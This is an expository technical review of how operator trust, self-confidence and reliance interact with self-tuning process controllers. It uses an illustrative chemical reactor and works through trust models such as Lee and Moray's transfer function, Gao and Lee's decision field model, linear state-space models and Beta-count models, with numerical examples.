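# Coupled dynamics of operator trust and learning controllers

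## The operator, the controller and the loop between them

Supervisory control divides work between a person and a machine. An automatic controller makes moment-to-moment adjustments to a process, while a human operator gives the controller instructions, watches the results and takes manual control when something looks wrong. Chemical plants and airliners on autopilot run this way.

The arrangement depends on the operator knowing when to leave the controller alone. Operators judge this largely from experience, so someone who has watched a controller do well for months will hand over more readily than someone who has watched it fail. For a long time, only the operator adapted. Engineers tuned the controller, and it kept those settings until an engineer changed them. Some controllers now change their own settings while the process runs, using data from the process. The operator and the controller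 then each adapt to conditions that the other has helped create. The practical concern is what state the two reach after weeks or months, and how close that state is to danger.

### A reactor that picks its own temperature

Take a chemical reactor whose contents give off heat as they react. A controller holds the temperature steady by opening and closing a coolant valve. Above 95 °C the cooling cannot keep up and the reaction runs away. The plant starts at a working temperature of 80 °C, but a hotter reactor turns more of the feed into product, so there is always a reason to run it a little warmer. One operator watches the temperature on a screen, along with several other units, and can switch the valve to manual at any moment. (The figures are illustrative.)

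The controller also retunes itself every few hours, using the plant's records to revise the working temperature. It raises the setting slightly after a stretch of steady running with good output. If the operator switched to manual and added cooling, the controller counts this as a sign that the setting was too hot and lowers it slightly.

That makes it a learning controller, which is one that changes its own parameters while running, using data from the plant. Here the parameter is a temperature, but in another plant it might be how far the valve opens for each degree of error. The safety margin is the distance between the present operating condition and the limit at which control or safety is lost. The reactor starts with a margin of 15 degrees. If the setting gradually rises to 90 °C, the margin shrinks to 5 degrees. A disturbance that raises the temperature by 8 degrees would then push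 the reactor past the limit, though it would have been harmless at the original setting.

### Trust, self-confidence and reliance

In a model of this operator, trust is a changing attitude towards how well the automation will do its task. Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, which much of the later work builds on, defines it a little more broadly, as an attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the operator's behaviour of leaving the controller in control, which an engineer can measure as a share of time or tasks.

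Lee and See insist on distinguishing trust from reliance. They borrow from social psychology a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, with other influences entering along the way. An operator may trust the automation and still not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision-support tools for industrial work, similarly finds that reliance depends not only on trust but also on perceived reliability, task difficulty, confidence and the demands of the context. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, report that trust and reliance generally rise together, but that the strength of the link varies widely.

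A log of switch positions records reliance and is only indirect evidence of trust. An operator who leaves the reactor on automatic for 95 percent of a shift may trust the controller, or may be busy with four other units. The distinction also matters for the coupled dynamics because experience changes trust, while the controller's data depend on what the operator does. A model that treats trust and reliance as one variable will predict that a busy operator and a trusting one respond alike to a fault, and there is no reason to expect that.

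Self-confidence is the operator's changing estimate of how well they could do the task by hand. According to Lee and See, operators with high self-confidence and low trust lean towards manual control, while those with low self-confidence lean towards the automatic controller. In one study they describe, errors by a car navigation aid reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. The estimate can also be wrong. In another experiment they cite, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system that copied their own performance exactly.

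Trust is called calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust, which exceeds the automation's capability, leads to misuse, and distrust, which falls short of it, leads to disuse. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

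A learning controller makes trust harder to calibrate because the controller's capability changes. The trust the reactor's operator builds at 80 °C is reasonable, because the controller has a 15-degree margin. Three months later, the controller has the same label on the same screen but runs at 90 °C, so much of the operator's experience comes from different settings.

### Once round the loop

Suppose the reactor's temperature trace stays nearly flat for a fortnight, output is up, and the operator's trust rises. The operator then checks the trace and switches to manual less often. Lee and See note that people may monitor highly trusted automation less, so their trust can keep growing even if occasional faults occur.

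The controller's records now contain fewer stretches of manual cooling, so it has less evidence against the present setting. It raises the working temperature by a degree. Output improves again and the trace still looks flat, which gives the operator another reason to trust the controller. The margin has shrunk from 15 degrees to 14, but nothing on the screen looks worse.

In other fields too, a model may learn differently when people correct it less. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) describes this risk for experts who label clinical text while seeing a model's suggestions. If they rely on the suggestions too heavily, their labels come to resemble the model's output, and the next model trains on its predecessor's mistakes. The paper does not measure whether this happens.

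How the plant records a correction matters as much as whether the operator makes one. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning robots, points out that human takeovers can hide a robot's failures unless the records separate human control from autonomous control. In its example of a robot washing a cup, the operator might step in to prevent a drop, reposition the cup or finish the wash, and the robot should learn something different from each. If the reactor's log held only temperatures, an operator's rescue would look like another hour of good control and would raise the setting. The survey also cautions that fewer interventions do not necessarily mean improvement. At the reactor, takeovers could fall because the controller has improved or because the operator has stopped watching.

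Information is also lost in a second, less obvious way. Controllers and operators both need excitation, meaning variation in the plant's signals that lets them tell good settings from bad. *Autonomous Neural Adaptive Control as a Self-Consistent Transfer Operator* (2026) notes that successful regulation can reduce this variation. For example, a flat trace at 88 °C contains very little information about what the reactor would do after a pump failure.

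The same equipment also produces feedback in the opposite direction. As the working temperature climbs, ordinary disturbances bring the reactor closer to the limit. One afternoon it reaches 93 °C and an alarm sounds. The operator trusts the controller less, watches it more closely, switches to manual and adds cooling. The controller's records now contain evidence against the hot setting. The working temperature comes down, which restores the margin.

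The corrective path works only if a near-miss comes before the accident and the operator sees it. A display that shows only hourly averages would hide the 93 °C peak and so block this path, but it would not affect the path that raises the temperature.

### Loops that reinforce, loops that balance, and settling

A busy restaurant can have both reinforcing and balancing loops. When a large party arrives and adds 4 decibels of noise, the other guests speak up to be heard, which adds more noise, so they speak up again. This is a reinforcing loop because it amplifies the original change. Some guests instead lean closer together or stop talking for a while, which makes the room quieter. Their response forms a balancing loop, which counteracts the change.

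Even without the balancing loop, the reinforcing loop does not make the noise grow forever. If guests raise their voices by half of any increase they hear, the first 4 decibels bring 2 more, then 1, then a half, and the total increase approaches 8 decibels. The noise settles at an equilibrium, a level at which nothing pushes it further. The equilibrium is stable if the noise returns to that level after a small disturbance, such as a burst of laughter. If the guests add 63 percent of their own 4-decibel contribution in the first three minutes, the time constant is three minutes, and after nine minutes they have added about 95 percent of it.

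The reactor can behave the same way. If a one-degree rise in working temperature leads, through trust and lighter checking, to a further half-degree rise, and each later rise is half the one before, the rises add up to two degrees and stop. Engineers call this fraction, with its sign, the loop gain. If it reaches one, each rise leads to another just as large, and the temperature does not settle. A dynamically stable system may still be unsafe, since an operator and controller that settle at 94 °C have only one degree of margin.

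Delay complicates the balancing path. Lee and See observe that when trust tracks the automation's capability poorly from moment to moment, it acts like a time delay and can make reliance unstable. An operator whose trust takes a week to catch up will still leave the reactor alone days after the setting became dangerous, and may still override the setting days after it became safe.

*Human-Machine Bidirectional Trust-Aware Analysis and Design for Human-Led Truck Platooning* (2026) deals with convoys in which automated trucks follow a human driver, and the follower keeps its own rating of the driver. When the follower performs well, the driver monitors it less and drives more naturally, and the rating rises. When the follower is unpredictable, the driver intervenes more and drives defensively. The follower then behaves more conservatively, and the driver's confidence falls again. The paper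 calls the second case a negative loop, but both cases are reinforcing, because a change in trust leads to further change in the same direction. In the reactor, intervention lowered the setting and fixed the cause of the distrust, whereas in the convoy it makes the follower's behaviour seem worse to the driver. Whether an operator's correction balances the loop therefore depends on how the machine responds to it.

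Distrust can reinforce itself in the reactor too. An operator who runs the valve by hand can't see how the controller would have done, so trust has little chance to recover. Meanwhile, the controller collects no data on its own control.

### Two literatures and little between them

Models of trust and models of adaptive control (the design of self-adjusting controllers) developed separately. Work on trust came out of psychology and human factors, and is usually traced to experiments on a simulated pasteurizer in the early 1990s. The equation from those experiments, as Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues set it out, takes the automation's performance and faults as inputs and gives trust as the output, with no term for the effect of trust on the automation. More recently, *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) fitted trust models to data from 51 people supervising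 a robotic system, but left for future work a system that estimates trust and adjusts itself in response.

Adaptive control has roughly the opposite gap. Habboush and Yildiz (2022), in *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay*, start from flight tests that showed unfavourable interactions between pilots and adaptive controllers. They model an adapting pilot, with a reaction delay, in a loop with an adapting controller, and prove that the errors of the combined system stay bounded if the delay is short enough. Putting two learners in one loop is the right structure, but the pilot in this model is always flying. The model doesn't represent a decision to hand over control, or an opinion of the controller that might change that decision. Yucelen, Yildiz and colleagues, in *Stability Analysis of Human–Adaptive Controller Interactions*, derive a stability limit for a similar arrangement,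 modelling the human as a linear response with a time delay. In *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (2026), a robot adjusts its assistance to a running estimate of the person's behaviour.

The fields have begun to overlap, and *Human Trust in Robots* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveys trust models together with their uses in control and robotics. Robot-learning researchers have instead modelled the moment when a person corrects the robot. The robot in *MILE* (2025) learns from data recorded both with and without human interventions. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) uses the observation that experts intervene less as a learning agent shows proficiency.

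Four searches of a large preprint archive in December 2026 found no paper that combines a model of changing trust with a plant controller that retunes itself online. This was a modest search, and such a paper may well exist in a control journal or conference volume.

The closest example comes from medicine. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a model that predicts deaths in intensive care and retrains on the results. A doctor who believes a false alarm may give a patient palliative care instead of treatment. If the patient then dies, the death enters the next training set as a correct prediction. The simulation used about 31,000 real patient records, and a trust level set the chance that each false alarm would overwrite the true outcome. With complete trust, the false-positive rate (the share of survivors wrongly predicted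 to die) kept growing over successive updates.

Adam and colleagues then let trust respond, setting it to one minus the model's previous false-positive rate. This balancing loop slowed the damage for one type of model but not for another, a random forest. Retraining had raised the random forest's threshold for sounding an alarm, which lowered its false-positive rate on the old training data. The simulated doctor's trust depended on that rate, which played the same role as the reactor's hourly-average display, so trust rose and the damage was not corrected.

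The simulation, which its paper describes as a worst case, assigns trust by formula and does not measure any clinician's trust. Its model also retrains in batches and advises a doctor, whereas the reactor's controller moves a valve. Still, the simulation includes both halves of the loop, which is rare. Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning*, give a more general theory of repeated retraining and link the reinforcing case to heavy use of predictions and close adherence to them. In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022), trust is a fixed setting of the simulation. Higher trust substantially delayed detection of a decaying model in one patient population but had little effect in another, because trust altered which patients remained in the monitored data.

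### The question and the order of work

Anyone responsible for a plant like the reactor needs to know whether a given operator and controller, starting from today's trust and settings, will settle at a stable equilibrium with enough margin left or use the margin up.

No finished model of the coupled system exists, so the analysis has to start from its parts. The first step is to model how experience changes the operator's trust and self-confidence, and how the two together produce reliance. The second is to model the controller, in particular how its retuning rule responds when the data change. Joining the models means making the controller's data depend on reliance and the operator's experience depend on the controller's performance. The combined model can then be tested for whether its equilibrium is stable and whether it has more than one. A model that passes these tests still rests on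 assumptions about a person, so its predictions need to be compared with experiments in which people and machines adapted to each other. The last step is monitoring, which continues for as long as the plant runs because the operator and the controller will keep changing after the analysis ends.

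## Modelling trust, self-confidence and the choice to rely

In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray of the University of Illinois ran the pasteurizer experiments on a simulated orange-juice plant. The operator could put each of the plant's two pumps and its heater under automatic or manual control. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021), each participant completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and rated their trust on a ten-point scale after every trial.

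In *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy*, Dekarske, Kong and Joshi (2024) describe a pump that stopped responding accurately to its setting on trial 26 and again on trial 40. One fault lasted a single trial, and the other continued through every trial of a day. Trust rose gradually while the pump worked and dropped sharply when it failed.

Dekarske and colleagues also caution that participants may have scored the plant's output and called it trust, because the instructions told them they would be assessing the plant's performance and listed trust among the criteria. This would make the link between trust and performance look tighter than it is.

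### The trust transfer function

Lee and Moray's 1992 paper summed up the ratings in a trust transfer function, an equation that turns a history of faults and performance into a history of trust. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, reproduce it with its coefficients, in a US Air Force report that tried to move the model into a cockpit. Multiplied out, it reads:

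T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + 0.296 F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − 0.013 P(t−1)

T is trust on the ten-point scale, and t counts six-minute trials. P is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible. F is the size of the fault, coded from 1 to 4 for average errors of 15, 20, 30 and 35 percent between the pump output the operator requested and the output delivered.

If performance holds steady at 80 and there is no fault, trust settles at about 9.1. A 35 percent fault that lasts one trial lowers trust to 6.2, and it recovers to 8.6, 8.8 and 8.9 over the next three trials. If the same fault persists, trust falls to 6.2, then 5.6, then 5.4, and levels out near 5.0. These figures assume that performance stays at 80 throughout, as if the operator made up for the faulty pump by hand. If performance also fell by 20 points and stayed there, trust would settle a further 2.3 points lower.

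The coefficient of 0.570 means that each trial carries over 57 percent of the previous trial's departure from the settled value, so the time constant is about 1.8 trials, or 11 minutes. Raeth and Reising report that Lee and Moray also tried going back two trials, but the extra term did not improve the fit. The 11-minute figure comes from novices working in six-minute trials with no danger to themselves, and there is no reason to expect the same figure for an operator who has run the same reactor for ten years.

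Dekarske and colleagues found more evidence that the order of events matters for trust. They paired 80 people with software agents in an online search game. When the agents' ability varied from one trial to the next, a time-series model predicted trust ratings better than an ordinary regression that ignored order.

The equation is hard to apply in new settings. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that there is no stated reason why trust should be a weighted sum of these particular quantities, and that the equation applies only where "fault" and "performance" are defined in the same way. Raeth and Reising encountered this second problem because a fighter pilot may face a complete failure of the automation, but Lee and Moray's fault codes stopped at 35 percent. They therefore assigned code 5 to a 100 percent fault. Lee told them that 45 percent would be a more natural reading of code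 5, but they kept 100 percent because they needed to cover total failure.

### From trust to the use of automation

Because reliance depends on self-confidence as well as trust, Lee and Moray's 1994 paper modelled the percentage of automatic control, A, from the difference between trust T and self-confidence SC:

A(t) = φ A(t−1) + a₁ [T(t) − SC(t)] + a₂ × bias + noise

The first term carries over past use, so behaviour has its own memory in addition to the memory in trust. The bias is a constant for each person that represents their inclination towards automatic or manual control. The weights φ, a₁ and a₂ come from fitting the data.

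Lee's (1992) dissertation on this series of experiments, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that the model accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variance in the use of the three automatic controllers. A further experiment with different faults gave similar results, and the fitted biases matched the operators' general attitudes towards automation. The percentages are high, but part of the fit comes from two things that are not evidence about trust. People who used automatic control on the last trial tend to use it on the next, and a constant for each person absorbs much of the difference between people.

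Still, the central idea has some independent support. The later dissertation *The influence of trust, self-confidence and task difficulty on automation use* describes a small body of research in which the combination of trust and self-confidence affected people's decisions to switch automation on, but the automation's accuracy and task difficulty did not.

In the last experiment in Lee's dissertation, operators looked more often at automation that they did not trust. The reactor's reinforcing loop depends on this link between trust and checking.

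### Gao and Lee's equations

The time-series models describe a pattern in data but not how an operator arrives at a decision. Gao and Lee (2006) set out to model that process in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*. Decision field theory, which the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend developed, treats a decision as a preference that builds up while a person considers the options, until it crosses a threshold and the person chooses. The theory originally dealt with a single choice. An operator faces the same choice repeatedly, and each choice affects what they see next, so Gao and Lee added an account of how beliefs carry over from one decision to the next.

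Their chain has four links, and the quantities run on a scale where 1 is full capability. It starts with a belief B about how capable the automation is. While the operator can see how the automation is doing, each step moves the belief part of the way towards the true capability C:

B(n) = B(n−1) + (1/b₁) × [C(n−1) − B(n−1)]

The parameter b₁, which is at least 1, represents how clearly the display conveys capability. With b₁ = 1, the belief matches the true capability after one step. With b₁ = 2, it closes half the remaining gap at each step, and with b₁ = 10, it closes a tenth.

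Trust follows belief at a rate s:

T(n) = (1 − s) × T(n−1) + s × B(n) + noise

Self-confidence has an equation of the same form, driven by the operator's belief about their own manual capability. Belief and trust have separate equations because the model follows Lee and See's account, in which beliefs shape attitudes such as trust. The noise term covers all other moment-to-moment influences on an attitude, such as wandering attention.

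Gao and Lee depart slightly from the original theory by multiplying the new input by s. In the original, a steady advantage of 0.3 for automation and a rate s of 0.5 would drive the preference up to 0.6. In their version, the preference settles at 0.3, the real size of the advantage. They therefore assume that an operator with enough time and a clear enough view ends up with the right opinion.

The operator's preference for automation is trust minus self-confidence, P(n) = T(n) − SC(n). An operator using the automation keeps it on until P(n) falls below −θ, and one in manual control stays there until P(n) rises above +θ. Gao and Lee expect the threshold θ to be higher when the decision is complex, important or risky.

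### A fault, step by step

In this example, b₁ = 2, s = 0.5 and θ = 0.27, and there is no noise. The operator starts with belief and trust at 1.0, self-confidence stays at 0.7, and the automation is on. The automation's capability then drops to 0.4 and stays there.

| Step | Belief | Trust | Trust minus self-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.30 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | +0.15 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
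| 3 | 0.48 | 0.59 | −0.11 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.51 | −0.19 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.47 | −0.23 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.44 | −0.26 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.42 | −0.28 |

The operator switches to manual at the seventh step. The automation has performed worse than the operator since the fault, so it has had control for seven steps when the operator should have.

The literature calls this slowness the inertia of trust. Belief lags behind capability and trust lags behind belief, so trust takes between two and three steps to complete 63 percent of its fall. The threshold θ then adds more delay than either lag. If θ were zero, the operator would have switched at step 3, when trust first dropped below self-confidence.

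A murky display costs far more. With b₁ = 10 and everything else unchanged, the switch comes at step 30.

This operator also never responds to a certain range of faults. Trust eventually settles at the automation's true capability, so the preference can fall below −0.27 only if capability is below 0.43. Automation with a capability of 0.5 stays on indefinitely, although the operator would manage 0.7 by hand. Once the operator has gone to manual, trust has to exceed 0.97 before the operator switches the automation back on. Between 0.43 and 0.97 the operator keeps whichever mode is already on, so identical automation can be running in one control room and switched off in another.

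Noise makes these thresholds less sharp. If the noise in trust and in self-confidence each has a standard deviation of 0.1, the preference varies by about 0.16 around its settled value. If capability stays at 0.6, the preference would then be past the switching line at roughly one step in seven. So a real operator would probably give up on mediocre automation eventually, and in the worked case would often switch before the seventh step.

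The size of that noise is worth checking before coding the model. Gao and Lee give its variance as 0.1 for their clearer display. They set the threshold at 0.27, which they describe as 1.9 times the standard deviation of the noise in preference. A variance of 0.1 would put the threshold at 0.85, and the printed value follows only if 0.1 is the standard deviation.

The modeller must also specify how long each step lasts. Gao and Lee took s = 0.5 from the 1992 study, which measured trust once per trial, but their simulated operators can switch several times within a trial, so their steps must be shorter. With the same s, trust therefore changes faster in real time. In the reactor example, a bad setting would stay in place for seven hours if each step lasted an hour, but for more than two days if each step lasted a shift.

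### Getting trust back

Suppose someone repairs the automation, restoring its capability to 1.0, just as the operator switches to manual control. What happens next depends on whether the operator can observe the automation while it is off.

In Gao and Lee's example from air traffic control, a controller who ignores the radar's information can still see how the radar is working. By contrast, nobody can tell whether a photocopier's automatic sorter works without using it. As a rule, automation that gathers information stays observable when it isn't being used, while automation that carries out actions does not. The reactor's controller moves a valve, so operators have to use it to tell whether it works.

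With observable automation, the belief equation keeps updating during manual control. Belief recovers, trust follows, and the operator switches the automation back on seven steps after the repair.

When the operator has no view of the automation, Gao and Lee replace the true capability with the belief the operator started out with:

B(n) = B(n−1) + (1/b₀) × [B(0) − B(n−1)]

The belief drifts back towards the operator's first impression at a rate of 1/b₀, regardless of the machine's present state. With b₀ = 50, the value that Gao and Lee found fitted best by a small margin, and a first impression of 1.0, the operator in the worked case takes about 149 steps to try the automation again. If nobody had repaired the fault, the operator would still return after the same number of steps, rediscover the fault and stop using the automation again.

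An operator with a slightly less favourable first impression of 0.9 might never return to automatic control. Trust levels out at 0.9 and the preference at +0.20, which is below the threshold, so without noise the operator stays in manual even though the controller works perfectly.

The choice of b₀ therefore matters a great deal for automation like the reactor's. Gao and Lee remark that setting it to 1 would simplify the model with little loss of fit. But with b₀ = 1, the operator forgets the fault as soon as the automation is off and switches the automation back on after five steps, two steps sooner than an operator who can watch it working, which is hard to believe.

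Gao and Lee compared the two kinds of automation in simulation, with the same faults and the same operators. Reliance was identical until the automation recovered. Afterwards, the operators who could observe it returned to it, while the others tended to stay in manual. Gao and Lee suggest that this may explain why experiments disagree. In Lee and Moray's 1992 study, trust did not fully recover after the pump improved, whereas in two other studies people returned to recovered automation without delay. The transfer function cannot produce the first result, because it returns trust to its old level within a few trials once the fault has gone and performance has recovered. Gao and Lee's explanation is good, but it relies on a simulation fitted after the experimental results were known. The studies also differed in other ways, so an experiment that varied only whether operators could observe the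 automation would be a much better test.

The same rule applies to manual control. An operator who leaves the automation on gets no news about their own ability, so a wrong estimate of it can persist for as long as the automation does well. (The model also treats the ability itself as fixed by outside circumstances, which leaves out skill that fades without practice.)

Recovery may be slower still than the transfer function and Gao and Lee's equations predict, because both give equal weight to good and bad experiences. Yang and colleagues asked 75 people to pick out pictures they had seen before, with advice from an automated aid that was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time. Trust fell more after wrong advice than it rose after right advice. It also rose more after right advice if the person had first answered wrongly alone, so trust depended partly on people's own performance, which is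 not an input to Gao and Lee's trust equation.

Not everyone shows this asymmetry. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* found both symmetric and asymmetric responses among 51 supervisors, and its fitted models classed about a third of them as pessimistic and 8 percent as optimistic. A modeller can allow for this by using separate rates for falling and rising trust. If trust in the worked case rose at 0.1 per step rather than 0.5, the operator would take 30 steps instead of seven to return to observable, repaired automation.

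### How well the model fits

Gao and Lee tested the model on an earlier study of another simulated pasteurizer, in which 24 people completed 38 trials of four minutes each. The first day had six trials without faults. The second and third days each began with six more fault-free trials, followed by ten in which either the automatic or the manual control was faulty. The fault grew over those ten trials. Half the participants had the automation faults first. Some heard a continuous sound that reflected the state of the plant, and the others heard meaningless noise.

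The comparison used the last 28 trials and 100 simulated operators. It covered the distribution of reliance, meaning the percentage of operators who spent each share of a trial in automatic control. The model accounted for 74 to 79 percent of the variance across the four conditions.

The correlation between model and data ranged from 0.73 to 0.90 for trust. For self-confidence it was 0.82 or higher except in one condition, where it fell to 0.47. Gao and Lee attribute much of that poor fit to a single participant whose self-confidence collapsed when the fault began, which could have such an effect because each condition had so few people. Participants' self-confidence also rose markedly when they took manual control during automation faults, as expected if people learn about their own ability only by using it.

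These percentages measure fit more than prediction, because Gao and Lee chose the parameter values partly by searching for those that matched the same data. They also say that the search may have missed the best values and that a good fit is not a sufficient test. The results of changing one parameter at a time are more informative. In the condition with sound and manual faults first, the chosen values gave 79 percent.

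| Change to the model | Variance accounted for |
|---|---|
| Perfectly clear display, b₁ = 1 | 80% |
| Very unclear display, b₁ = 100 | 35% |
| Trust ignores new evidence, s = 0 | 38% |
| Trust equals current belief apart from noise, s = 1 | 77% |
| No threshold, θ = 0 | 6% |
| High threshold, θ = 0.7 | 4% |

The data constrain the threshold well. Operators in the study spent nearly all of a trial in one mode or the other, and a model that switches back and forth or never switches cannot reproduce that.

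This experiment is very weak evidence for the values of b₁ and s, which set how quickly belief and trust change. Removing the lag between belief and trust altogether makes the model two percentage points worse, and removing the lag between capability and belief makes it one point better. Gao and Lee sensibly kept b₁ at 2 because the plant's display was plainly not perfect, and s at 0.5 because of the earlier study. A study of coupled dynamics depends heavily on these lags, since they determine how long a dangerous setting lasts before the operator reacts. With so little evidence behind them, 2 and 0.5 should not be used in a safety calculation as if they were measured constants of human behaviour.

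The experiment also did not test the branch of the model most relevant to the reactor operator, who can no longer observe a controller after switching it off. Every trial began in automatic mode, so participants saw the automation working every four minutes, whether or not they chose to. Gao and Lee therefore treated the automation as always observable and manual control as observable only when in use. They never compared the equation for a switched-off, unobservable controller with participants' trust in automation.

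For some purposes a smooth curve is more convenient than a threshold. Across many simulated decisions, the percentage of automatic control follows a logistic function, an S-shaped curve, of the difference x between trust and self-confidence:

y = 100 / (1 + e^(−5.13 (x + 0.09)))

When trust equals self-confidence, the curve gives 61 percent automatic control, because the starting values are biased towards automation. The share rises to 88 percent when trust exceeds self-confidence by 0.3 and falls to 25 percent when trust is 0.3 lower. Near the middle, a change of 0.1 in the difference moves reliance by about 13 percentage points, and that slope partly determines the loop gain when the operator works with a learning controller. The slope of 5.13 comes from a curve fitted to the simulation's output, with an R² of 0.97. Earlier experiments with real operators found the same general shape, which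 gives some support for the form of the curve but not for the value of the slope.

### Capability as an input

Gao and Lee describe their model as a closed loop, and it is one in the sense that the operator's choice of mode determines what the operator sees next, which changes the belief behind the next choice. But the choice does not affect the automation. The automation's capability, C, is an external input at each step, and in the validation it came from the experimenters' fault schedule. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues likewise list the need for known capabilities as a limitation.

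That is reasonable for a controller with fixed settings. The timing of a pump fault does not depend on what anyone thinks of the pump. But the reactor controller's capability next week depends partly on the operator's trust this week, so the model has to calculate C(n) rather than take it as an input.

Gao and Lee acknowledge a second difficulty. Human factors research has no standard definition of automation capability, and a single value for it would probably be hard to estimate in a complex system. They used the occurrence of faults as a proxy, but warn that this may not suit plants where other influences, such as environmental disturbances, are important.

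The stand-in would hide the danger in the reactor. A controller that runs without a fault scores 1.0 whether it holds the reactor at 80 °C or 90 °C. Moving from 80 °C to 90 °C would therefore leave belief, trust and reliance unchanged in the equations while removing most of the safety margin. These three would change only when a near-miss occurred, and with the numbers in the worked case the operator might then take another seven steps to act. A usable version needs separate variables for the performance the operator can see and the safety margin, with a rule for when a shrinking margin begins to affect that performance.

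## Choosing a trust model and fitting it to operators

A trust model for the reactor has to allow for a controller whose performance changes over weeks, predict reliance, and have few enough parameters to estimate at a plant with perhaps six operators. Gao and Lee's model could meet these requirements, but there is little evidence for its rates. The main alternatives differ even in how they predict one failure will affect an operator who has just seen twenty successes.

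### A linear model with memory

A state-space model describes a system by a few quantities whose present values, together with the latest input, determine the next ones. Akash, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic modeling of trust in human-machine interactions*, built one for trust in an obstacle-detection sensor. With the terms regrouped from the version that Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues give, the model has two equations:

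T(n+1) = (1 − αe − αc − αb) T(n) + αe E(n) + αc CT(n) + αb BX

CT(n+1) = (1 − γ) CT(n) + γ T(n)

T is trust, from 0 to 1. E is the latest experience, here 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Cumulative trust, CT, is a running average of past trust that gives recent values more weight. Expectation bias, BX, is what the person expects of the automation, and it stays fixed during an interaction.

As an illustration, set αe = 0.2 and the other three coefficients to 0.1, and start T, CT and BX at 0.6. The first success raises trust to 0.68. After twenty successes, trust is 0.844 and cumulative trust is 0.792. A failure then gives:

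0.6 × 0.844 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.792 + 0.1 × 0.600 = 0.646

Five more successes bring trust back to 0.83. Most of the recovery has a time constant of about two trials, and cumulative trust adds a slower component with a time constant of about 14 trials.

In *Computational Modeling of the Dynamics of Human Trust during Human-Machine Interactions*, Hu, Akash and colleagues (2019) fitted a model with the same three influences to data from two experiments. The first, with 581 people, raised and lowered trust several times. The second, with 333, separated misses from false alarms. Participants in the United States had lower trust than participants in India and reacted more strongly to misses, so coefficients fitted to one workforce may be wrong for another. The reactor's controller can also make both kinds of error, by cooling too late (a miss) or cooling when there is no need (a false alarm).

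### Counting successes and failures

*Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) keeps two running totals instead. Each success adds an amount ws to a total α, and each failure adds wf to a total β. Predicted trust is α / (α + β), the average of a Beta distribution, which is a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1.

One of Guo and Yang's illustrations uses ws = 20 and wf = 50. With these weights, if α starts at 60 and β at 40, initial trust is again 0.6. Twenty successes raise α to 460 and trust to 0.92. One failure then raises β to 90, and trust falls to 460 / 550, or 0.84.

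| Moment | Linear model | Success-and-failure count |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| After 20 successes | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| After one failure | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| After five more successes | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Trust falls less in the count model than in the linear model and recovers far more slowly, taking 29 successes to return to 0.92. The gap between the models widens with experience. After 200 successes, a failure still lowers trust by 0.20 in the linear model but by only 0.01 in the count model.

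Guo and Yang tested the count on 39 people who steered four simulated drones while looking for threats with the help of an imperfect detector. They predicted each person's trust from the other 38 people's data and the person's own occasional ratings. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for an adapted version of Lee and Moray's equation. They attribute the smaller error partly to the fact that the count grows steadier over time, as did most participants' trust, which varied early and then settled.

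That steadiness makes sense if the automation's ability never changes. The model assumes this, and Guo and Yang list it as a limitation. The reactor's controller does change. After months of evidence from 80 °C, an operator modelled this way would hardly react to the first near-miss at 93 °C. Some real operators may behave like that, but a safety analysis shouldn't assume it by accident.

The simplest fix is to reduce the success and failure totals over time. If both shrink by 5 percent before each trial, a failure after 200 successes lowers trust by 0.12 instead of 0.01. *Mathematical Modeling of Trust Calibration for Human–Automation Safety* (Wen and Mounir, 2025) adds forgetting and drift to a Beta model, but demonstrates it only on simulated drivers.

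### Hidden states and thresholds

Neither of these models includes self-confidence. In *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023) treat trust and self-confidence as two hidden states, each either low or high, and infer them from behaviour and ratings. The chance of moving to high trust depends on current trust, current self-confidence, what the automation does and how the person's score has changed. Self-confidence follows a similar rule, so each state can affect the other.

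Williams and colleagues had a good reason for the extra complexity. Lee and Moray subtracted self-confidence from trust, which predicts manual control whenever self-confidence is higher. Williams and colleagues cite a signal-detection study in which people relied on the system even when their self-confidence was higher than their trust. They also found cases that the subtraction gets wrong using their own model, which they trained on data from 340 participants in a game.

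The drawback is the amount of data needed to fit the model. Each combination of inputs needs eight transition probabilities, so four combinations need 32, and the modeller still has to link the hidden states to something observable. Two levels are also coarse for a reactor that drifts by a degree at a time.

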